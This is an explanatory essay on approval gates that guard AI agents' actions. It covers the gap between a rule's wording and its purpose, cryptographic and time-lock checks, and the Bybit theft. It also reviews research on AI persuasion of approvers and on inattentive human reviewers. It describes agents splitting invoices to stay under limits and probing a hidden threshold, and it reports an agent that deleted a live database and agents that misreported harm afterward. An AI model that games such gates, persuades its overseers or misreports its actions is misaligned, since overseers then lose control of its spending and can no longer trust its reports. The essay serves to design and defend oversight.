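# Automated approval gates that cannot be persuaded, and the gaps in their rules

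## Approval gates, their parts and the two ways they fail

An approval gate is a check that a requested action must pass before it takes effect. When a shopper holds a card to a reader, the bank's computers approve or decline the payment. A shop assistant who needs a supervisor's signature before giving a refund also faces a gate. Every gate has a requester, the person or AI system that asks for the action, and an approver, which may be a person, a rule or a trained model.

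Software engineers now build such gates around AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands, sending email or paying bills, instead of only producing text. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents on large language models (LLMs), the models behind today's chatbots, reports that most agent systems in production use have points where a human operator can inspect a proposed action and approve or reject it. The operator is a weak spot because a requester can argue with them, deceive them or wear them down. Engineers can replace the operator with a fixed rule, which is a condition that someone writes in advance and a computer applies mechanically to set inputs. Argument has no effect on such a rule, but a requester can sometimes satisfy its wording while defeating its purpose.

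### The payment gate

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to buy its supplies. The agent watches stock levels, compares prices, places orders and asks for the money to pay the invoices. A gate between the agent and the company's bank account follows one fixed rule. It releases any payment of up to £10,000 to a supplier on the approved list and refuses every other payment. The managers who set up the gate wanted to ensure that no person or machine spent a large sum without a manager's considered consent.

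The company is invented, but firms already sell the pieces. In *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, Fourez (2026), Mastercard's chief digital officer, describes agents that manage procurement and make cross-border payments for an organisation. With Mastercard's *Agent Pay for Machines*, a business approves an agent's plan by setting a spending limit, and the agent then buys and pays within it. Amazon Business says automated purchasing needs machine-readable policies, including preferred suppliers and approval thresholds. These are vendors' descriptions of their own products, so they show what a company can buy but not how many companies have bought it.

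The closest match to the invented gate is in the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), Google's specification for payments by AI agents. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines checks that software can run on each payment. One compares the amount with a maximum, and another checks that the payee is on a list of allowed merchants. In the specification's worked example, the maximum is $200 and the list has one shop, so a payment of $199 to that shop passes both checks. AP2 also offers an optional budget check, which adds up what the agent has already spent under the same authority. The invented company's gate has no such check and evaluates each payment separately.

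### One request, from asking to effect

On a Tuesday the agent asks to pay £4,200 to a packaging firm for cartons. The request gives the payee and the amount, and the agent attaches a note explaining that the cartons will run out on Thursday. The gate checks only the payee and the amount, not the note. It fetches the approved list from the company's records and finds that the firm is on it and that £4,200 is below the £10,000 limit, so it instructs the bank to send the money.

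The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has standard names for these stages. In NIST's *Glossary*, a policy information point supplies the information needed for the decision, a policy decision point computes the answer, and a policy enforcement point puts the answer into effect. Enforcement needs its own name because an agent can ignore a decision that nothing enforces. If the purchasing agent also held the password to the bank account, it could pay without going through the gate. *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, describes a real case from July 2025, when an agent on the coding platform Replit erased a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. The agent had been given the instruction repeatedly, but nothing enforced it, and the agent held working credentials for the live system.

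The requester need not be human. NIST's *Guide to ABAC Definition and Considerations* covers attribute-based access control (ABAC), which decides requests by the properties of the requester, the thing requested and the circumstances. It allows for requests from a "non-person entity" such as an autonomous service, and adds that a computer always acts on behalf of some person or organisation with the authority to act. The purchasing agent therefore spends on the company's authority and has none of its own. It also should not approve its own requests. Hu, Kuhn and Yaga, in *Verification & Test Methods for Access Control Policies/Models*, describe the usual safeguard, which is to bar anyone who requests expenditure from also approving it.

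*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) uses the term "approval object" for what an agent asks a person to allow or reject. It can be as broad as "restock the warehouse" or as specific as "pay £4,200 to this firm for these cartons". A manager who approves the broad version has not considered any particular payment, because the agent will choose the suppliers and amounts later. UT Austin teaches the specific version, in which an approval covers one exact effect, expires after a short time (fifteen minutes in the slides), works only once, and becomes void if any detail changes before the software acts.

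AP2 distinguishes a closed mandate, which authorises one finalised purchase, from an open mandate, which records the user's limits before any particular purchase exists. The company's £10,000 rule works like an open mandate, because the managers consented once, in advance, to a whole class of payments and will never look at most of them.

No part of the gate contains the rule's purpose. NIST distinguishes natural language policy, which people write for people, from digital policy, which a computer can execute, and warns that ambiguous wording in the first can make it hard to encode. Someone has to translate one into the other. In the example, "large" became £10,000, and a good part of "considered consent" became a supplier's place on a list. Neither translation is exact. The specification gap is the difference between what a rule permits and what its purpose permits.

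### Who or what decides

A manager who approves expense claims is a familiar example of a human approver. If a second taxi fare puzzles her, she can ask about it before deciding, and she can draw on anything she knows, including things nobody thought to put on the form. How well she judges depends on what she is shown and how much she has to review. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* advises developers to show reviewers the agent's proposed action, reasoning, data sources and likely consequences, and to reserve human review for riskier requests.

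An unpersuadable gate bases its decision only on a fixed set of inputs, never on what the requester says in its own favour. A cash machine with a daily limit of £500 works this way, refusing a request for £600 however good the customer's reason. Engineers want the same property in gates for AI agents. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) proposes that the language model suggest actions and a separate, deterministic check (one that always gives the same answer to the same inputs) enforce the rules. The check runs outside the model, and persuasive text cannot sway it. The model may still propose something unsafe, and the check guarantees only that a refused proposal does not become an action.

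A gate can be fully automated and still open to persuasion. A spam filter, for example, uses a model trained on past messages to score each new one and let it through or divert it. Senders can influence the outcome by changing their wording, because the model judges the wording. A company could similarly put a language model at its payment gate to read each invoice along with the agent's note. The model would catch oddities that no one had written a rule for, but it would also read the requester's case for approval. AWS warns against relying on an LLM to rate the risk of a request when the LLM reads the same untrusted content, since hostile text could lead it to mark the request as low-risk. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026), a design for governing companies' AI agents, raises a separate problem. It treats an LLM's verdict as variable advice because the same request may not get the same answer twice,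 whereas anyone can rerun a fixed rule and check the result.

Designers often mix these approvers. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement that first applies rules for outright refusal, then rules for automatic approval, and leaves the rest to a human. This is a hybrid gate, which combines a fixed rule with human or learned judgment. The payment gate is not a hybrid, since a payment that fails its rule is refused with no route to a manager.

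### Wrong approvals and wrong refusals

A gate can make a wrong approval, which lets through a request it was meant to stop, or a wrong refusal, which stops a request it was meant to let through. The payment gate can make both errors, as four requests show.

| Request | The rule | The purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| £4,200 to a listed packaging firm for cartons | releases | allows | correct approval |
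| £8,000 to a listed manufacturer, one of five invoices for a £40,000 machine that no manager has considered | releases | forbids | wrong approval |
| £60 to an unlisted plumber for a burst pipe | refuses | allows | wrong refusal |
| £25,000 to an unlisted firm that no manager has heard of | refuses | forbids | correct refusal |

Security engineers have long had names for these errors. Hu and colleagues call it privilege leakage when someone gains access that the safety requirements prohibit, and privilege blocking when a system denies someone access they are entitled to. They also describe the errors using two sets, where R is the set of requests that the rules grant and P is the set that the intended policy would grant. If R lies wholly inside P and is smaller, the gate makes only wrong refusals. If P lies wholly inside R and is smaller, it makes only wrong approvals. If neither set contains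 the other, the gate makes both errors, as the payment gate in the table does. Tightening the rule does not necessarily reduce both errors. A limit of £1,000 would stop the £8,000 invoice, but it would also stop the cartons, and the plumber would still go unpaid.

A gate that refuses everything never makes a wrong approval, because R is empty. It is safe by one common definition, since NIST's *Access Control Policy and Implementation Guides* counts a state of access control as safe if no permission can leak to someone unauthorised. A company with such a gate would lose no money to bad payments, but every legitimate request would be a wrong refusal, and the company would run out of cartons by Friday. Hu and colleagues add that the correct privileges must stay accessible to the people entitled to them, and NIST notes that access controls can affect an organisation's ability to perform its mission.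 A low count of wrong approvals is therefore little evidence that a gate works well unless one also knows what it refused.

The two errors rarely do equal harm. The plumber can come back tomorrow with a manager's cheque, leaving a wet floor in the meantime, while £8,000 sent to a manufacturer may be hard to recover. This is one reason designers lean towards refusal. AWS recommends a safe fallback, normally blocking the operation, when no reviewer answers in time, and UT Austin tells students never to treat an operator's absence as permission. Leaning towards refusal makes most sense when an action is irreversible or would be very damaging if wrong. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* sorts requests by these two properties. It makes less sense to lean towards refusal when delay itself does the harm, as when a hospital refuses a doctor access to a patient's record in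 an emergency.

### What a capable AI requester changes

A requester cannot persuade the payment gate's rule, as it could persuade a manager who decided each request. But the rule consists only of a number and a list of names, and does not include the company's reasons for choosing them.

Human employees have always been able to exploit either weakness, by pleading with the boss or by splitting an invoice. AI agents make both more serious because they are good at arguing and at finding routes the rules permit.

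An agent can write the manager a fluent, specific case for every payment, tailored to what that manager worried about last time. It can answer an objection within seconds and, after a refusal, return with a better version with almost no effort. None of this requires bad intent. An agent tasked with keeping the shelves full may respond to a refusal with its best argument simply because the argument serves the task. The argument may contain nothing false and still leave out the one fact that would have made the manager hesitate.

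When the gate is a rule, the same agent can look for a form of the purchase that passes. It can vary the amounts, dates and supplier, and try far more combinations than a clerk would have patience for. Keeping the rule secret would not help much if the agent can test requests without paying. It could find a limit anywhere between £0 and £100,000, to the pound, in seventeen yes-or-no answers by halving the range each time. A long-serving employee might find the same gap and not use it, because she understands what the limit is for or fears the conversation that would follow. The company cannot assume that either reason would restrain a purchasing agent, and the rule does not provide that restraint itself.

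## What it takes for a gate to be impossible to persuade

The payment gate releases £4,200 for cartons whatever the agent's note says about Thursday. To state that property exactly, let x be the inputs the rule uses (the payee, the amount and the approved list) and let m be anything else the requester says. Write G(x, m) for the gate's decision. A gate is unpersuadable if, for every x and any two messages m and m′,

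G(x, m) = G(x, m′).

If the inputs stay the same, changing the message never changes the decision. An agent that sends no message gets the same decision as one that argues brilliantly.

The payment rule passes this test. A manager fails it, because she might hold the carton payment when it arrives without explanation but release it if she reads in a note that stock is running out. A language model that reads the note along with the invoice also fails. The manager may be right to release the payment, since the note may be true and relevant, but a gate that satisfies the formula can't use any reason given in the note, good or bad.

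If the designer counted the note itself as an input, every gate would meet the definition. A workable safeguard is to count an entry as an input only if the requester cannot change it and still get the same action. The amount and the payee pass this test, since an agent that understates £4,200 as £400 gets a payment of £400. A stated reason fails, because the agent can change it and still get the same payment. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) presents the Open Agent Passport, a specification from Uchibeke's company, APort Technologies, for checking each action of an AI agent before it happens. Its sample rule for refunds requires an amount, a currency and a reason code from a permitted list. Unless some other system compares the code with the customer's order, the code works as a message rather than an input, because an agent that fails with one code can ask for the same refund under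 another.

Developers of agent gates more often advertise determinism, which is a different property. The two can come apart. Engineers can set up a language model to give the same answer every time it reads the same text, yet it may still give a better answer to a better-written plea, which makes it deterministic and persuadable. Some customs halls have a button that picks travellers for a search at random. Nobody can predict its answer and nobody can talk it round. (For a random gate, the formula compares the chances of approval.)

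### Automated gates that read the request

Some products use a language model as the gate, as Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code does in its auto mode. Developers can instruct or train such a model to discount special pleading, which may make it much harder to influence. But the formula covers every possible message, and testing cannot try them all. With the payment rule, an engineer can read a few lines of code and confirm that the note never enters the calculation.

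Uchibeke reports a live test of his own product, with a $5,000 bounty, in which attackers tried to talk an agent into forbidden actions. Social engineering succeeded against the model 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy, but none of 879 attempts succeeded under a restrictive policy enforced outside the model. The two policies differed in how much they allowed, so the result suggests that deceiving the model gained attackers nothing once an outside check forbade what they wanted. It does not show how many legitimate requests the restrictive policy would have refused.

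*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) compares agents given only written rules for handling confidential records with agents given the same rules plus an external check on every exchange with the records. The researchers work at Redpanda Data, a software company that runs a version of the system they tested. A run failed if protected data reached the agent, if an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or if it completed a forbidden change. The failure rate was 57.6% with written rules alone and 0.2% with the external check. The share of tasks the agents fulfilled also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%, because the policy blocked some of the assigned work, though many of the lost completions had been unsafe. The failures include ordinary mistakes as well as successful manipulation, so 57.6% isn't a measure of persuasion alone. Millstone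 and colleagues attribute the weakness to relying on one fallible reasoner both to interpret hostile text and to enforce its own limits.

A trained model need not be persuadable, however. A bank's fraud detector that scores the amount, time and place of a card payment, and reads nothing the customer writes, satisfies the formula. A model can become persuadable when it reads what the requester writes, and designers can limit how much of that it sees. Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, gave a language model structured facts about what a software tool could do, along with explicit rules, and asked it whether an agent could use the tool. It got all 20 test scenarios right, as did two versions built from hand-written rules. When the researchers removed the explicit rules from its instructions, it got 15 right, with four wrong refusals and one wrong approval. They had written the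 scenarios alongside the rules, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how the model would handle unfamiliar cases. The drop to 15 still shows how much a model's verdict can depend on the wording it receives, even when the facts stay the same.

### What a cryptographic gate checks

Suppose the company allows payments above £10,000 if the finance director signs them digitally. She holds a private key, a long secret number, and the gate holds a matching public key, which need not be secret. Her software converts the payment instruction into a string of bytes and combines those bytes with the private key to produce a signature. The gate then runs a calculation on the bytes, the signature and the public key, and the signature either passes or fails. If anyone changes £12,000 to £92,000 after she signs, it fails. Without the private key, nobody has a practical way to produce a signature that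 passes.

A yes proves that someone signed exactly these bytes with the director's key. It doesn't rule out a thief using her key, or show that the director read the instruction, understood its effect or agreed to it. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026), a study of cryptocurrency wallets, attributes the difficulty to engineers having designed signing for computers to verify, not for people to interpret. Wallets often show users only fragments of what a signature will authorise. People in the field call approving data you cannot understand "blind signing".

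A signature also stays valid after its first use. If the gate checked nothing else, an agent could submit the same signed instruction every morning and the company would pay each time. To make each approval work only once, the gate must record which ones it has already accepted, as UT Austin teaches. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) ties each permission to a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the request. In Fatmi's own tests on a single machine, all 10,000 attempts to reuse an old permission for a new request failed. Payment law contains a similar rule. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (2026) explains that, under the European Union's technical standards, the code that authorises a payment must be specific to the amount and the payee, and becomes invalid if either changes.

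A signature threshold spreads the decision over several people. The gate stores n public keys and approves only if at least k of the matching private keys have signed the same bytes. With three directors and a threshold of two, a thief needs two keys, and the company can still pay if one director loses hers. In general, an attacker needs k keys, and the company can lose up to n − k without being locked out. Raising k makes theft harder but lockouts more likely.

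A time lock needs only a clock. It releases each request after a set delay, such as 24 hours, however urgent the requester says it is. The delay stops a bad request only if someone who can cancel it reviews it in the meantime. Someone who can only cancel is a less useful target than someone who can approve, because she can't speed up a payment, but a requester could still talk her out of cancelling.

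A spending cap, like AP2's optional budget check, needs a running total. If the company has already spent s today, the gate approves a payment of a only if s + a is no more than the cap, and then adds a to the total. Uchibeke's sample agent may spend at most $5,000 in one transaction and $25,000 in a day, so it can make five payments of the largest size before the gate stops it. The same request can pass at nine in the morning and fail at five in the afternoon without anyone having persuaded the gate, because the running total is one of its inputs and has changed. If two payments arrive together and the gate checks both against the old total, both may pass when only one should. The permission system for AI agents in *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) avoids this by handling calls one at a time and deducting from the allowance before the action runs, so an email that fails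 to send still uses up the allowance.

### What deterministic enforcement promises

These checks are narrow, and so are their designers' guarantees. Uchibeke claims that every valid request gets an answer, that a missing policy leads to refusal, and that no action runs without approval. His guarantees assume that the software running the agent calls the check every time, that the check works as designed, and that nobody has stolen the signing keys. They exclude actions that fall within an agent's authority but have unintended side effects. Fatmi promises that identical actions get identical decisions under the same policy and system state. His guarantee doesn't cover whether an action was sensible, and he argues that a gate that tried to judge this would no longer be deterministic.

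Ravindran and Deochake write that "determinism is not the same as correctness". A wrong rule, a missing exception or an incomplete fact can still produce a wrong decision, and a deterministic gate will repeat that decision every time it gets the same input. When the researchers deleted the rules about combinations of actions from one of their hand-written versions, the gate still judged all 12 single actions correctly but approved four combinations that it should have refused, such as reading private data and then sending something to an outside address.

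Software can leave out some of a policy's limits, even when the policy itself is correct. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a user whose policy limits both the recipient and the content of an agent's email, but the credential the agent receives includes neither limit. A mail server can then check the credential correctly and still let through a message that the policy forbids.

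Millstone and colleagues say their system cannot repair a limit that is valid but mistaken. Automated analysis can find rules that contradict each other or never apply, but it cannot determine what the organisation wanted. These researchers all argue for enforcement by fixed rules, and some sell it, so their agreement on this point is more convincing than the success rates they report.

### Where persuasion gets back in

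The formula holds the rule and its inputs fixed while the message varies, but in a working company neither stays fixed for long. The gate's decision is G_r(x), where r is the current rule and x is the inputs. People choose r and supply much of x, so a message that leads them to change either one can change the outcome even if the gate never processes the message.

The people who set a gate's rules can be persuaded before the gate exists. When the managers chose £10,000, they may have relied on the purchasing agent's summary of past invoices. If the agent emphasised late deliveries and passed over the overpayments, the summary could have led them to set a higher limit. A bad argument that influences the limit can do more harm than one that gets a single invoice approved, because the gate will apply the limit to every payment until somebody notices.

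Someone must also be able to change the rule or make exceptions to it. After the gate refuses a payment to an unlisted firm, the agent can write to the clerk who maintains the list and argue for adding the firm. If the clerk agrees, the next request passes. Administrators may have even wider power. Uchibeke's specification refuses every action when the checking service is down, but it lets operators allow actions instead during development or a change of systems, and logs that they did so. Millstone and colleagues' design reduces the number of people an agent could usefully persuade. The owner of the data sets the most that any agent may do, and the people who build agents can only tighten that limit. A human approver can release a request that the owner's rules have put on hold but cannot reverse an outright refusal, though an agent could still persuade the owner to change the rules.

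Key holders decide whether to sign, and the gate checks only that a signature exists. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues say their software confirms that an approval exists and uses it up, but doesn't check whether the reviewer judged correctly. A director with 60 requests in her queue may sign the last 30 without reading them, and experiments on human approvers have measured how often such errors happen.

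An attacker can also get past a gate by altering the data it relies on. In an example from Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues, a rule allows an agent to send a report only to the address that the company directory lists for Alice. If an attacker has altered the directory, the rule works as written and the report goes to the attacker. At the payment gate, a fraudster could write to the accounts department to say that a listed supplier has changed banks. If the clerk believes the letter and updates the account number, the next £4,200 goes to the fraudster. The gate approves the payment because the payee's name is still on the list and the amount is still below the limit.

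### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, staff at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit began a routine transfer out of a cold wallet, which stores funds offline for safety. The wallet had a signature threshold, so several employees had to sign. According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, their screens showed what looked like a legitimate transfer to the intended destination, but the instruction they signed gave attackers control of the wallet. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation, which is associated with the wallet software, described the instruction in its findings as a "disguised malicious transaction".

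Bybit (2025) put the loss at more than 400,000 units of the cryptocurrency ether and a related token, worth over $1.5 billion. Within days, the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributed the theft to North Korea. Bybit (2026) reported that it had recovered about $48.4 million by August 2026, and that exchanges and other firms had frozen roughly another $30.5 million. Together, these amounts are about 5% of the loss.

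The attackers deceived the signers, who would surely have refused if they had known they were giving away the wallet. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* points out that the attackers did not break the cryptography behind the signature threshold. Enough genuine keys had signed the exact bytes that the wallet then acted on. By the definition above, the gate was unpersuadable before, during and after the theft, but its inputs were signatures, and it could not distinguish one given in error from one given with understanding.

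This case also shows when a higher threshold helps. Suppose two of three people must sign, and each has a 10% chance of approving a false request. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two approve it is 2.8%. If all three rely on the same display, and a false display deceives either all of them or none, the chance is 10%, the same as for one signer. A fourth or fifth signature then adds nothing unless the new signers have another way to see what they are signing.

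The Wilson Center suggests two measures that might have stopped the theft. A preview of the transaction's real destination would have let the signers check what their screens showed, and a delay on large withdrawals would have given Bybit time to review the transfer and freeze the funds. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* proposes that independent signing machines decode the exact bytes, determine their effect, and compare it with the customer's request. These machines don't rely on the display that deceived the employees, but they must decode the bytes correctly and have an accurate record of the request. The decoding and the record may be easier to protect than the display.

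### The case for binding oneself in advance

If people can still be deceived at so many points, a company might ask why it should give up its managers' judgment at the gate. One classic answer comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain by losing the power to concede. He imagined a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house that is worth $16,000 to anyone else. If the buyer just says he won't go above $16,000, the seller has little reason to believe him. But suppose he makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. A seller who knows about the bet has nothing to gain by holding out for more.

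Shops use the same reasoning when they post a sign saying that staff cannot open the safe. The sign protects the cashier as well as the money, since threatening someone who cannot comply is pointless. Likewise, an agent that knows the payment gate ignores its notes has no reason to improve them. The sign works only if people see and believe it, and the same is true of the buyer's bet. Schelling also recognized that a bargainer may commit to terms the other side cannot accept, and then both lose a deal that each would have wanted.

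Schelling's buyer binds himself against an opponent, but the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster was interested in people who bind themselves against their own later judgment. In the Greek story behind his *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to pull the ropes tighter if he begs for release. They have wax in their ears, so they can't hear the song or his pleas. Elster considered Ulysses less than fully rational, because he needed the ropes, but not helpless, because he foresaw his weakness and planned around it. Elster required that self-binding start some process in the outside world. A manager's resolution to be careful with large payments doesn't qualify, because she can drop it later, but a limit in the payment software does if she cannot lift it when she changes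 her mind.

But the ropes would have held just as well if circumstances had changed. If the ship had been heading for a reef that only Ulysses could see from the mast, his crew would have ignored his warning along with his begging. Ulysses also knew what the temptation would be, roughly when it would come, and that it would end once the ship had passed the island, but the managers who chose £10,000 were writing for an indefinite future, with prices and suppliers they could not foresee. They were also binding other people, such as the staff left standing in water when the gate blocks a plumber's payment. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster came to doubt that constitutions are acts of self-binding, because those who write them often aim to constrain others.

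A company can write exceptions in advance, but only for changes it foresees. It can name a person who may override the gate, but that person can be talked into overriding it for a bad reason. A time lock on changes to the rule partly solves this problem. If a new limit or a new name on the list takes effect only after 48 hours, managers who have been persuaded to make the change cannot release the money that day, and they have two days to find a flaw in the argument that convinced them. But if the only listed carton supplier goes bankrupt overnight, the same delay leaves the company without a carton supplier for two days.

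## How people who approve requests are persuaded, deceived and worn down

Suppose the company drops its fixed rule and has a manager decide every payment. The agent asks her to pay £8,000 to a listed manufacturer, the first of five invoices for a £40,000 machine the company doesn't need, and she approves it. The company's records will show what she decided and when, but not why she got it wrong.

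The approver may have been convinced by the agent's argument for buying the machine. She may have taken the invoice for a routine parts order because her screen didn't show the other four invoices. She may have approved the request without reading it because it was her sixtieth of the afternoon. Or she may have thought the machine was a waste of money, refused twice, and given in when the agent asked a third time.

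A remedy for one of these failures can be useless or harmful for another. More detail on the screen helps a manager who lacks information, but it gives a tired manager more to skip. A shorter queue helps the tired manager but not one the agent has convinced.

Researchers also need different tests for argument, misinformation, inattention and pressure. They can measure the force of argument by asking people what they think before and after a conversation, misinformation by showing different approvers different amounts of detail about the same request, and inattention by planting a bad request among routine ones. Pressure is harder to isolate, because the approver must first refuse and then change her answer without having heard a new reason. Recent experiments cover argument, misinformation and inattention, and for pressure there is a well-documented incident from July 2026.

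### Argument

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI systems can out-argue skilled people. Most of the team work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. They ran four preregistered experiments, filing their plans before collecting data, and analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

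In three of the experiments, each participant rated a proposed UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. The conversations typically took about 14 minutes. The persuader was either an AI model or a person, and the researchers did not tell participants which. They measured the effect of persuasion by comparing the ratings with those of people who had chatted with an AI about something neutral.

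The AI models moved opinion more than skilled human persuaders did. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved it by 4.6 points more. Professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm moved opinion by 6.9 points, and the AI models moved it by 5.9 points more. In the first two experiments, the researchers also estimated each human persuader's effect separately, and none exceeded the AI average.

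The models' advantage seems to have come from writing more, and faster. A debater's typical reply was 54 words long and took about a minute and a half, while the models produced 294 words in under a second. After two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them, debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. But when the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (estimated difference 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

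Limiting the AI to human speed also cut the number of checkable factual claims it made, from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate.

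A long note from an agent, full of specific figures, may persuade a manager whether or not the figures are right, unless she checks them. The company could limit the length and number of notes, but this would probably only reduce their effect, because the AI held to human speed still did about as well as the coached debaters, who moved opinion by 9.7 points.

Shifting someone's view of a policy, though, is very different from getting them to approve something dangerous. The participants had no reason to resist, since nothing depended on their answers and nobody had asked them to guard against bad arguments. An approver's job includes refusing requests, and she may have to answer for a mistake. She must also say yes or no, so a ten-point shift in her view changes her decision only if she was already close to approving.

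Among participants who at first opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with humans, depending on the group of persuaders. But the debaters had picked these policies because they expected to argue them well. An agent that requests permission to erase a live database can't choose what to argue for, and the case against erasing it may be obvious.

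In the fourth experiment, participants talked with an AI model or a canvasser and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The AI's advantage therefore extended to behaviour, but Hackenburg and colleagues call the stakes low, and a careful person has no duty to refuse a children's charity. They also cite earlier work in which effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated, so a large change of opinion doesn't imply a large change in what people will do.

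Persuasion also fades, but that offers little protection for approvals. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That loss would matter a great deal to a political campaign, but the manager at the payment gate needs to agree only until she clicks, and the money may be gone before she changes her mind.

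An older test did ask for an approval, but only in a game. According to *AI-Box Experiment*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, set it up around 2002 to test his claim that a superhuman AI could talk a person into releasing it from an isolated computer. One player plays the AI and the other plays the Gatekeeper, who wins by talking for two hours without releasing it. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, a later player's account, says the rules forbid real bribes and do not count a release obtained by a trick. Another account, also titled *AI-box experiment*, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that he played three later games after people offered him money, won the first, lost the next two and then stopped. The rules keep the conversations secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether a losing Gatekeeper was persuaded, got tired or was playing along. The games are also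 weak evidence about real gates because approving a request at a real gate has consequences.

### Inattention

A requester doesn't need to persuade an approver who has stopped reading the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study that tested this with 1,053 paid testers. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study, where an agent repeatedly asked for permission to run commands. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the research firm running the study recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

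Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked the command. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Testers did worse later on, which fits habit or fatigue better than poor understanding alone, since answering 50 prompts does not make people forget what a command does. Some testers may still have read the command and failed to see the danger. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and Anthropic does not report whether it randomized when each person saw the command.

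Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It published the study when it announced that a trained model would replace most permission prompts in Claude Code, and it reported in the same article that the model blocked 89% of the commands. The testers were not protecting their own files or projects, and they may have cared more about finishing the task than about a stranger's test machine. A developer with a year's work on the disk might read more carefully, but she might also be in more of a hurry, and she would see dangerous commands less often than once in a session. The 13.6% is therefore good evidence that people can miss obvious dangers in a stream of prompts, but it is not a general rate of human error.

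If one reviewer catches 13.6% of dangerous commands, adding a second who independently catches the same share would raise the total caught to only about 25%. The total would be lower if long queues tired both reviewers.

In ordinary use, people reject 3% of Claude Code's individual permission prompts but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Anthropic suggests that many users click through the prompts by reflex. The low rejection rate alone doesn't prove this, because most commands are probably harmless. If one in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. The 39% doesn't measure how well people catch danger either, since users may reject a plan because they prefer another design. But the gap suggests that people engage more with a plan, which they see as a whole and can compare with what they wanted.

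Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded them for harm and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in which a trained model had approved the actions. These percentages apply only to flagged sessions, and the two groups may differ in other ways because users choose which mode to work in. Even so, people also let harmful actions through in real work, where the files are their own.

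Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off Claude Code's permission checks or told it to stop asking about shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, found the same retreat from reviewing requests in 290 public reports about coding agents and files. "YOLO" ("you only live once") is a nickname for settings that let an agent act without asking. Confirmed harm, such as an agent wiping an entire drive, appeared in 158 reports. The rest described demonstrated attacks, or weaknesses that had not yet hurt anyone. The researchers judged that user review had contributed to the problem in 105 reports, and in 80 of these the user had approved everything automatically. Some had done so to avoid answering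 hundreds of prompts in a session.

People post about disasters far more often than about times when nothing went wrong, so these reports cannot show how often automatic approval leads to harm. They do show that a gate can fail after its designers have finished it, because a gate that requests approval too often gives the approver a reason to switch it off.

### Misinformation

Reading every prompt does not protect users if the prompts leave out the information they need to decide, a problem Zhong and colleagues found in 31 of the reports. One prompt asked for permission to run "python3 setup.py", a routine command for installing software. The command runs whatever code the file contains, so a developer who read the whole prompt would still not know what she was approving.

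Asking the agent may not help either. Among the reports of harm and demonstrated attacks in which the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% and made false claims about what had happened in 11%. In one report, an agent erased a file and immediately announced that no problems had occurred.

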